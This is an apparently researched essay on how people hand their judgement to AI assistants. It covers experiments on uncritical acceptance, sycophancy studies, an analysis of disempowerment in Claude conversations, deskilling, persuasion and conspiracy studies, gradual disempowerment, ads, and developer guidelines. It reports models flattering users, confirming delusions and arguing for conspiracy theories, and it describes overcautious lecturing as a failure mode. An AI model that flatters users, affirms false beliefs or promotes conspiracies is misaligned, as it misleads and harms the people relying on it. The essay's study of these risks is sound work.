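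In another of the experiments, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in a group without pay or feedback, and followed its correct answers slightly more often. They had become better at telling good answers from bad ones, not just more suspicious, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people rarely get immediate feedback on advice about their lives.

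Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The term may overstate the evidence, because the researchers recorded which answer people gave but not how hard they had thought about it. Some may have read the explanation carefully and found it convincing, as people find the wrong answers to these puzzles convincing even without an AI. GPT-4o normally solves such puzzles, so participants also had reason to trust it. Still, those who scored higher on a test of reasoning ability were less likely to follow the wrong answers, and those who said they trusted AI were more likely to, which suggests that many people could have caught the errors if they had looked harder.

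AI can also lead people to answer questions they would otherwise decline. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's kit. They chose details that people seldom write about, and an AI model that nearly always got them wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 and reduced the share of correct answers from 28% to 10%.

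In the next experiment, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering paid only if they were more than 50% sure. A reminder of these stakes appeared before every question. People without AI declined 41% of the time, compared with 8% for people with AI. In a further experiment, the AI's answer appeared on the screen automatically, like an AI summary in a search engine. When no money was at stake, the share of questions people declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

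The experiments show how easily an AI's answers can replace a person's sense of not knowing. That matters for the woman with the tax forms, because she would have gone to an accountant if she had realised she didn't know the answer. The experiments don't show how often AI leads people into error, because participants had no particular reason to suspect that an AI would be bad at film trivia, and three leading models often got all but the hardest question right.

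### When the AI takes your side

A sycophantic assistant can mislead people by agreeing with them, because its agreement can feel like a second opinion when it isn't one. If the woman and her assistant reach the same answer independently, the chance that it is right rises from 70% to about 95%, because they are both right on 63 of the 66 questions where they agree. If the assistant only repeats what she already thinks, the chance stays at 70%.

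In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. When the forum's users had decided the writer was in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

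The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI for eight rounds. Half got a version that endorsed their behaviour about as often as commercial models did, and half got one that disapproved of it. For example, a man who had missed his brother's birthday dinner after an argument might hear either that he had been right to protect his time or that his brother had probably been hurt.

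Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were half a point less willing to apologise, make the first move or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one.

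People also rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to go back to it. Many called the AI "objective" or "fair". In one experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those who were told it came from an AI trusted it less, but it swayed them just as much.

However, the experiments compared an AI that approved with one that disapproved, with no neutral version and no group that talked to nobody. Some of the difference may come from the critical AI making people more apologetic than they would otherwise have been. Cheng and colleagues did try neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. The experiments also measured what people intended to do shortly after reading or chatting, not whether they made up with anyone.

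Being more willing to apologise isn't always good either. In the imagined quarrels, there was a broad consensus that the participant's side was in the wrong. In the real ones, the researchers heard only one side of the story, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. A woman whose partner blames her for everything might be better off with an assistant that tells her she did nothing wrong, but a sycophantic assistant would tell her partner the same thing.

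### What 1.5 million conversations with Claude contain

Experiments can show what happens when an AI is wrong or flattering, but not how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

Anthropic considers a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. In its example, a woman is deciding whether to quit her job. Claude might give her a false idea of how well she would suit other work. It might lead her to put salary and job titles ahead of the creative work she cares about most. Or she might send, unchanged, a cover letter written by Claude that stresses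 qualifications she isn't confident in and leaves out her real reasons for applying.

Researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what someone's values are or what they did next, so Sharma and colleagues measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation would lead to one of these outcomes. They had AI models read the conversations. A smaller Claude model removed those where disempowerment was unlikely to be relevant, such as most requests for help with code. A larger one rated the rest from "none" to "severe" and summarized the patterns it found, so the researchers could study them without reading anyone's messages, which protected users' privacy.

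| Potential for | What a severe case looks like | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user systematically leaves moral questions to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, appearing in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

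Claude usually distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with something they had suggested, rather than by making something up. For example, some users suspected that colleagues or the police were following them, and Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED". Users also often asked Claude for value judgements, such as whether a partner was manipulative or whether they themselves had done wrong, and accepted a firm verdict about someone Claude knew only from the user's account.

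The most common pattern in the action category was scripting. Some users asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest, sent its message more or less word for word, and came back with the reply to ask what to send next. Claude supplied the emojis and told them how many hours to wait. In a few dozen cases, users returned to say they regretted sending a message to a partner or relative, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Signs that someone had acted against their own values in this way appeared in about 1 in 5,600 conversations.

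In most of these cases, Claude gave people the verdicts and scripts they asked for, and didn't push them towards anything they had resisted. Sharma and colleagues also looked at conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when users showed signs of having acted on a script and regretted it, but it stayed high when they had adopted a false belief. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy is grateful to the assistant they think helped uncover it, so a company that relies on ratings would count the conversation as a success.

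In the rated conversations, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. People may be handing over more of their judgement, or the change may only reflect who was leaving ratings. For instance, as models make fewer simple mistakes, fewer users may leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations would then make up a larger share of the ratings.

### How far to trust these rates

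The rates of severe cases are so low that a few classification errors could change them a lot. If the AI wrongly labelled just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the severe cases of distorted beliefs. When the researchers compared the AI's ratings with human ones, more than 95% were within one level of each other. That is reassuring about the overall pattern, but the AI could still have rated many moderate cases as severe.

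Other problems make the rates too low. The first filter missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. People may regret a message without going back to say so, or never find out that a belief they adopted is false. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their counts of actual harm as a minimum. The data also come only from Claude, which is used heavily for programming, and a companion app might have much higher rates.

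A rate per conversation also doesn't show how many people are affected, because the researchers couldn't follow users from one conversation to the next. Someone who has three conversations a day has more than 1,000 a year. If severe cases of distorted beliefs occurred at random, over half of such users would have at least one within a year. The cases probably cluster among far fewer people, who may each have dozens. The difference matters a great deal because one bad conversation is much easier to recover from than a year of them.

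Another objection is that the study would mostly miss a gradual loss of the habit of deciding for oneself. Suppose a man asks an assistant every day what to cook, how to answer his sister and whether to go to a party, and the advice is always good. He believes nothing false and regrets nothing, so each conversation might look harmless. Yet after five years he may find it hard to choose anything without asking. The researchers did look for signs of dependence, and found severe ones in about 1 in 2,500 conversations, but they could detect dependence only if the user mentioned it or it showed within a single conversation.

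We don't know how common that kind of loss is. The objection may also be too broad, because it would apply to a person who always asks a well-read friend what to read next, and that person hasn't obviously lost anything important. The closest evidence is about skills that are easier to test.

### Do skills fade when AI does the work?

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because a machine now does the work. One of the few direct tests of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres where such software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. It compared colonoscopies done without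 AI in the three months before the centres introduced the software with those done on "off" days in the three months afterwards.

A 2025 study in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using AI to detect polyps. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. They may have got used to waiting for the software to mark a spot and searched less carefully when it was off.

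This was not a randomised trial, so the two periods may have differed in other ways. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, for example, and adenomas are more common in older people. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, points out that seasonal changes or other differences between patients could still explain it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also advises caution about blaming AI alone. The average number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, did not change.

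Even if AI did cause the fall, patients as a group may have been better off. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the centres had that gain with AI and a 6-point loss without it, they would find adenomas in more patients overall by using AI in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. They used it in about 53% of those studied after its introduction. But the gain may be smaller in everyday practice than in trials, and patients examined without AI would still have been less likely to have an adenoma found than before.

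A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it was removed. For less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last periods in either group.

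The two results may both be right. The Polish doctors worked some days with AI and some without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using AI, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. But the trial was small, and some of the less experienced doctors did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last period.

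Learners have no established skill to return to, so they might seem to be at greater risk. The only evidence about them from colonoscopy is encouraging, but it comes from a study of just six doctors. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it.

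Practising mathematics with an AI can leave students less able to do it on their own. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. Some practised with an ordinary chat assistant based on GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints instead of answers, and some with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary assistant scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with the hints version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary assistant scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the hints version scored about the same as those without AI.

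Students with the ordinary assistant could ask for the answer, which improved their practice scores but meant they got less practice at working out answers themselves. The tutor version avoided most of this harm, but its large advantage during practice also disappeared in the exam. The AI tutoring trials that the World Bank reviewed found a small average gain in learning, so the Turkish result isn't inevitable. How well people do with AI is a poor guide to what they can do without it, and students may not notice the difference until the exam.

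### Skills people can afford to lose

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make anyone's life worse. Sharma and colleagues give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have GPS. They don't count this as disempowerment, because the sailors can still tell where they are and go where they want. Most people who can't do long division or remember phone numbers aren't disempowered either.

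Navigation is a safe skill to hand over. The sailor chooses the destination, and GPS only helps her reach it. GPS is very reliable, and she will often notice if it fails, because the harbour isn't where GPS showed it. She might want a paper chart on board in case the power goes, but she doesn't need to practise with a sextant every night.

The colonoscopy result is more worrying. The doctor and patient still choose the goal, but neither can tell when the doctor has missed a growth, and the patient may not find out for years. A hospital can manage this risk by tracking detection rates, as the Polish centres did, and by making sure doctors can work without the software when they have to. It can also decide to accept some loss of unaided skill in return for finding more growths overall.

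Judging one's own life differs from other skills because people use it to choose their goals and to tell whether they are being well served. A woman might ask an assistant how to answer every difficult message from her oldest friend. Losing her knack for phrasing apologies does little harm as long as she still knows whether she is sorry. But if she also stops asking herself that, and sends an apology or a rebuke because the assistant recommended it, she can no longer tell whether its advice suits her, and she may lose the friend without knowing whether she wanted to.

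How bad this is depends partly on what makes a life go well. A hedonist would object only if the woman ended up less happy, and a good enough assistant might make her happier. Someone who thinks autonomy is good in itself would see a loss even if she were happier. But the hedonist also has a practical reason to worry, because the woman's own reactions are the best evidence anyone has about whether the advice is making her happy, and she has got out of the habit of paying attention to them.

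Most people who ask an AI for help with a message are far from handing over their judgement. Asking can strengthen a person's judgement, for instance when an assistant points out how a friend might have felt and the user realises that she was unfair. She still has to recognise the description as true. Teenagers who have asked an assistant about every quarrel since they were 12 may have had much less practice at that. None of the studies described here followed people for long enough to find out.

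## Who gains influence when many people rely on the same AI systems?

When many people rely on the same AI assistant, whoever decides how it answers gains some of the influence that relatives, newspapers and local experts used to have. If millions of people ask it about a vaccine, a tax proposal or a candidate, its mistakes and leanings can affect a whole society, even when each conversation looks harmless.

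### A thousand advisers or one

Suppose 1,000 people in a county want to know whether they can still register to vote. If each asks a different adviser, each adviser has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the mistakes are independent, about 50 people will get a wrong answer, and 95% of the time the number will be between about 36 and 64. Now suppose they all ask one AI model, which is also wrong 5% of the time and tells everyone the same thing. Usually everyone will get the right answer, but one time in 20 all 1,000 people will get a wrong one.

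Separate advisers and a single shared model both give 50 wrong answers on average, so someone who cares only about her own risk has no reason to prefer one over the other. The choice does matter for the county as a whole. With separate advisers, a person with the wrong answer will probably hear the right one from a neighbour, but when everyone has asked the same model, the neighbours will confirm the mistake. Some harms also grow faster than the number of mistakes. Fifty missing voters will rarely change a local election, but 1,000 might. On the other hand, a developer who learns of the shared model's mistake can correct it for everyone at once, while nobody could track down 50 bad advisers.

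Real life falls somewhere between these cases. Human advisers share errors too, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and neighbours watch the same news, and copies of one model don't always give the same answer. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured the overlap on 50 forecasting questions. The errors of two copies of the same model had an average correlation of about 0.68, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. If *n* forecasters have errors with correlation *ρ*, they are worth about

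*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten copies are therefore worth about 1.4, and by the same formula even 1,000 copies would be worth only about 1.5. When ten copies traded in a simulated market, they got 67.6% of the questions right, no better than the 70.2% that one copy managed alone.

Agreement between models is not always a bad sign. Two good models will agree on most easy questions because both are right, and a misleading question may fool advisers who have nothing in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) points out that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we choose.

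A shared system can also make a group's decisions worse while making each member more accurate. Suppose ten employers consider the same strong applicant. If their recruiters each wrongly reject her 20% of the time, independently, all ten will reject her about once in ten million cases. If they all switch to one program that wrongly rejects her only 10% of the time, each employer makes fewer mistakes, but she now has a one in ten chance of getting no offer. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves the related result that the overall quality of decisions can fall when everyone adopts the same, more accurate algorithm, even if nothing unusual happens.

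### Do people start to write and think alike?

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) summarises research which found that people who write with AI tend to end up with similar styles, even when they use models from different companies. The effect may be uneven, because students who already enjoyed writing tended to add their own thinking to the AI's text, while those who found writing hard were more likely to use it unchanged.

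AI can narrow the content of writing as well as its style. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compared AI-written book reviews with the human reviews they were based on, and found that the AI reviews were overwhelmingly positive and differed much less from book to book. Someone choosing between two novels learns little if both get warm praise. But less variety is sometimes an improvement, as in advice on how long to cook chicken.

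*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which models favour common phrases and ideas, users absorb them, and people then repeat them in their own speech and writing. There is much better evidence that models favour common phrases and ideas than that people come to think alike. A woman who asks an assistant to tidy up a letter to her member of parliament may lose some of her own phrasing but keep her complaint. If she asks it what to complain about, its suggestions may replace her own complaint as well as her wording.

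### How much AI can change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of whether AI can change opinions. In the study, 19 language models tried to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Different versions of GPT-4o moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written, and more than a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

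The researchers also tested what makes a model more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |
| Using ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to provide facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Using a newer GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |

Personal information made the least difference in this study, though many people fear that AI will use it to find each voter's weak spot. AI was most persuasive when it made many claims that sounded factual, but this also made it less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinion by about 16 points, with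 nearly 30% of its claims inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average condition.

The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, since telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive. Perhaps a model that has to produce more and more claims runs out of good ones.

Developers without the biggest models can also build persuasive AI. The researchers took a small model that anyone can download and trained a second model to choose, from at least 12 of its draft replies, the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, the same as an earlier version of GPT-4o.

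*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports later experiments comparing AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

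Participants were poor at spotting falsehoods. Whether they felt that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. People who can't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones have to depend on whoever built or instructed the model.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect the effect of the human persuaders. Participants were also paid, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, longer than most people would spend talking to a political party's chatbot.

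Persuasion can also be used to reduce suffering and increase well-being. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p compared with a neutral chat, and Claude raised it by about 21p. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

### Correcting false beliefs and creating them

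In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported that a conversation with an AI could substantially weaken people's belief in a conspiracy theory, with effect sizes of 0.79 and 1.15. Many researchers had thought such beliefs were nearly immune to evidence. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) has since replicated the result. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and the AI responded to their reasons. Average belief fell by 14.6 points out of 100, compared with 1.4 points in a group that talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs. Nearly a quarter of those who had thought their theory was probably true ended up thinking it was probably false.

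The researchers then removed one feature at a time to see which ones mattered. Telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. When they told the AI to persuade without using facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 for the usual version in the same experiment. This suggests that people were responding to the evidence, and that a friend with the same facts might do as well.

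The method works even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested it within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Belief fell by about 7 points more than after an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than after reading a list of the known facts. Evidence was mixed on whether people then became less prone to believe other conspiracy theories.

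An AI can also increase people's belief in a conspiracy theory. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about theories they were unsure of, then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against them. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. People rated the AI's arguments as stronger when it argued for the theory, and reported learning more new information. The ordinary GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and about as effectively.

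Two findings are more encouraging. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its arguments for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its arguments against them worked about as well as before. The instruction did not remove the problem, because a model can still mislead by carefully selecting true facts and leaving out others.

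The researchers also gave four newer models the same instructions, including permission to invent evidence. Three argued for the theory: Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, Grok 4 by 21 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against it, and belief fell by 14 points. Ordinary users would not normally encounter an assistant with such instructions, but whether a propagandist can use a model this way clearly depends on choices its developer made.

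### The gradual disempowerment argument

Persuasion is one way for people to lose influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader way that would not require anyone to change their mind or any AI system to rebel. Its argument has six steps.

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without them.
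3. If AI does more of the work and thinking, these systems will need people less, and both kinds of influence will weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, such as addictive entertainment, AI will pursue the reward more effectively.
5. The damage will spread, because a company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend its money on lobbying and advertising.
6. People could eventually lose the power to command resources or affect what happens to them, and might even struggle to stay alive.

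People have influence partly because businesses and governments need them. A café serves ordinary people because they have money, which they mostly earn by working. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. A ruler who orders soldiers to fire on a crowd has to worry that they will refuse. If AI replaced workers and soldiers, and taxes on AI profits replaced income tax, these reasons to take account of people would weaken, even if the constitution stayed the same. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil, which often need their citizens less and listen to them less.

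They distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people are comfortable and perhaps richer than they are today, but have little say in where society is going. In the worse one, people can't afford land, energy or food because AI-run businesses outbid them. Even the milder outcome would be a loss for anyone who values autonomy for its own sake.

One objection is that people would notice the process and vote to stop it. Kulveit and colleagues reply that each step would look attractive, since a firm or country that refused to use AI would fall behind its rivals, and that those who profited would use their influence to resist change. These are reasons to think that stopping the process could be hard, but they don't show that voters would fail. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments in many countries treat them well because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has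 remained one. A supporter of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and soldiers, and that pensioners live in countries run by people who expect to retire. History can't settle this, because we have no example of a democracy that could do without nearly all of its citizens.

Another objection is that governments can restrain companies, and voters can restrain governments. If AI took people's jobs, for instance, the state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend for their income on a state that no longer needed their taxes. This income would solve the immediate problem of poverty, but people would have less power to object if the state later reduced it.

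Economists often note that earlier machines destroyed some jobs and created others. But those machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, whereas AI might eventually do nearly all cognitive work, including the new jobs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. A pause would only delay the process, but if AI stopped well short of replacing most workers, the third step would fail, and so would the rest of the argument.

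Parts of the argument are well documented. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes, and some companies already blame AI for job cuts. But workers' share of American national income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, according to figures Kulveit and colleagues cite, so the large shift they fear had not appeared in those figures. They suggest tracking workers' share, along with AI's share of the economy and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Tracking these would give people a better chance of noticing a loss of influence while they could still vote to reverse it.

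### What providers earn money from

The companies that run AI assistants already have a great deal of influence, and how they earn money affects how they are likely to use it. With a flat monthly subscription, a user who chats all night pays no more than one who asks two questions a week, but costs the company more in computing. The company still wants the heavy user to renew, so it has a reason to make the assistant pleasant and hard to give up. Advertising adds a reason to encourage more conversations, because each one is another chance to show an ad.

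Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called ads a "last resort" in 2024 (Total Retail, *OpenAI to test ads on ChatGPT*). OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, for adults on ChatGPT's free plan or its cheapest paid plan, Go. By October, ads were available in 89 countries, more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, and ChatGPT had over 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. At the start of December, the company's finance chief said ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $3 billion after a Cyber Monday spike, up from $2 billion before the holidays. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), which reports these figures, adds that the higher rate may not last.

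Not every company has followed. In February, Google said it had no plans for ads in Gemini, though it showed them in its AI search tools, and Anthropic had come out against them, according to Rumage (2026), in *Ads Are Coming to ChatGPT. What Does That Mean for Users?*

OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have responded to before, so someone asking about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a language model infers what the user wants over the course of the conversation and runs the auction between advertisers. OpenAI promises that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it labels ads and keeps them separate from the answers, and that advertisers can't see anyone's conversations.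 During the test, it also kept ads away from health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off in exchange for fewer daily messages.

If OpenAI keeps these promises, a man asking about his chest pain won't get an answer that favours a sponsor's pills. Keeping ads away from mental health also means the company doesn't earn ad money directly from a conversation with someone in distress. But OpenAI described that rule as part of the test and said it would expand as its safeguards improved.

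The promise about answers doesn't cover other design decisions. A company could keep advertisers from influencing any answer and still design the assistant to end each reply with a tempting question, because longer conversations bring in more money. But time spent is a poor measure of benefit, as the Mindsurf trial in Mexico showed.

So far this is a worry about incentives, not a finding about ChatGPT. OpenAI says its measures of user trust have not fallen since the ads began, but people can trust an answer that has changed for the worse. Outside researchers could check by asking the same questions from accounts with and without ads and comparing the answers. Ad revenue is also still modest. Ads bring in $2 billion a year, which is less than $2 a year per weekly user, while a Go subscription costs $8 a month, according to Search Engine Journal.

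### Who decides what an assistant says by default

Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways persuasive AI could concentrate power. Rich companies, parties and governments could buy the best systems and out-argue everyone else. Or, if everyone had equal access, power could pass to the companies that build the systems, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The researchers also note that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a large one.

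The companies that build AI assistants have an advantage because they can reach more people. Suppose a party's chatbot has long conversations with 2% of voters and moves each of them by 10 points, which moves the average across all voters by 0.2 points. An assistant that half of voters use would move the average by 0.5 points if it moved each user by only one point. These figures are invented, and the persuasion experiments used models instructed to persuade, so neither is evidence that any company's assistant is pushing voters in one direction.

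A political lean in an AI assistant would be hard to detect. Journalists can collect a party's leaflets and compare them with what the party said last year, but an assistant's answers appear in millions of private conversations, each worded a little differently. A developer might also introduce a lean without meaning to, for instance by training on ratings from people who mostly share one outlook.

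## How can an assistant be designed to help without taking over?

Developers can't read an assistant's replies before users do, so they have to decide in advance how it should treat people and train it to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish long documents describing the behaviour they want. Both companies want their models to answer people's questions and serve their deeper interests without making decisions for them. These aims can conflict, and they are hard to train for because it is much easier to find out whether people liked an answer than whether it helped them.

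### What Anthropic and OpenAI say they want

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, which it uses to train Claude. *Claude's Constitution* lists five things Claude should consider when someone asks for help: what the person wants right now, the goal behind the request, standards they haven't mentioned, their right to run their own life, and their long-term well-being. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention any other bugs it notices. If Claude disagrees with how they want the bug fixed, it can object but should then try to fix it their way.

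The constitution's test for dependence is whether the person "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. Many people who ask for code don't want a programming lesson, but someone who has said they want to learn might. Claude can give a person emotional support while showing that it cares about them having other support too. Anthropic wants people to come back to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it does them good, not because they feel compelled to.

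Anthropic also warns Claude against being overprotective by lecturing, adding needless warnings or assuming that people can't handle information. Askell and colleagues worry that training Claude to follow even a narrow rule, such as always recommending professional help in emotional conversations, could teach it more generally to put protecting itself ahead of the person it is talking to.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so they can use good judgement where their instructions run out. The new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent (which OpenAI calls the foundation), harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose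 and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's view that a model will fail people in situations they didn't foresee if it only follows instructions literally or tries to win immediate approval. But a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually think as a decision they have already made.

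The two companies differ most in method. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of principles and rules for action, and the constitution as an attempt to give Claude a good character. OpenAI may have widened this gap in its October revision by cutting back passages about loving humanity and being curious. Askell and colleagues accept that rules are easier to predict and check, but think judgement copes better with unforeseen situations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* argues for a clear public framework for how AI should behave.

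OpenAI starts from what the user is trying to do, while Anthropic explicitly includes the user's long-term flourishing in what it means to help. In an ordinary conversation the results may be much the same, since both companies want the model to voice its concerns and then respect the person's choice. Neither wants the model to comfort people with falsehoods. Anthropic rules out even white lies, so Claude shouldn't tell a grieving daughter that an ambulance could not have saved her father if it might have.

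### Three ideas of what it means to help

These documents reflect an older disagreement about what helping someone involves. An assistant could do what the person asks, do what they would want if they had thought it through, or help them work out what they want.

People who favour doing what the user asks can point out that users usually know far more about their own lives than an assistant does. A user may know, for example, that a colleague has already ignored five polite emails. An assistant that does as it is told is also predictable, and if the result is bad, the user can see which request led to it. The danger is that it may indulge users in requests they later regret. Some Claude users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, although it had given them exactly what they asked for.

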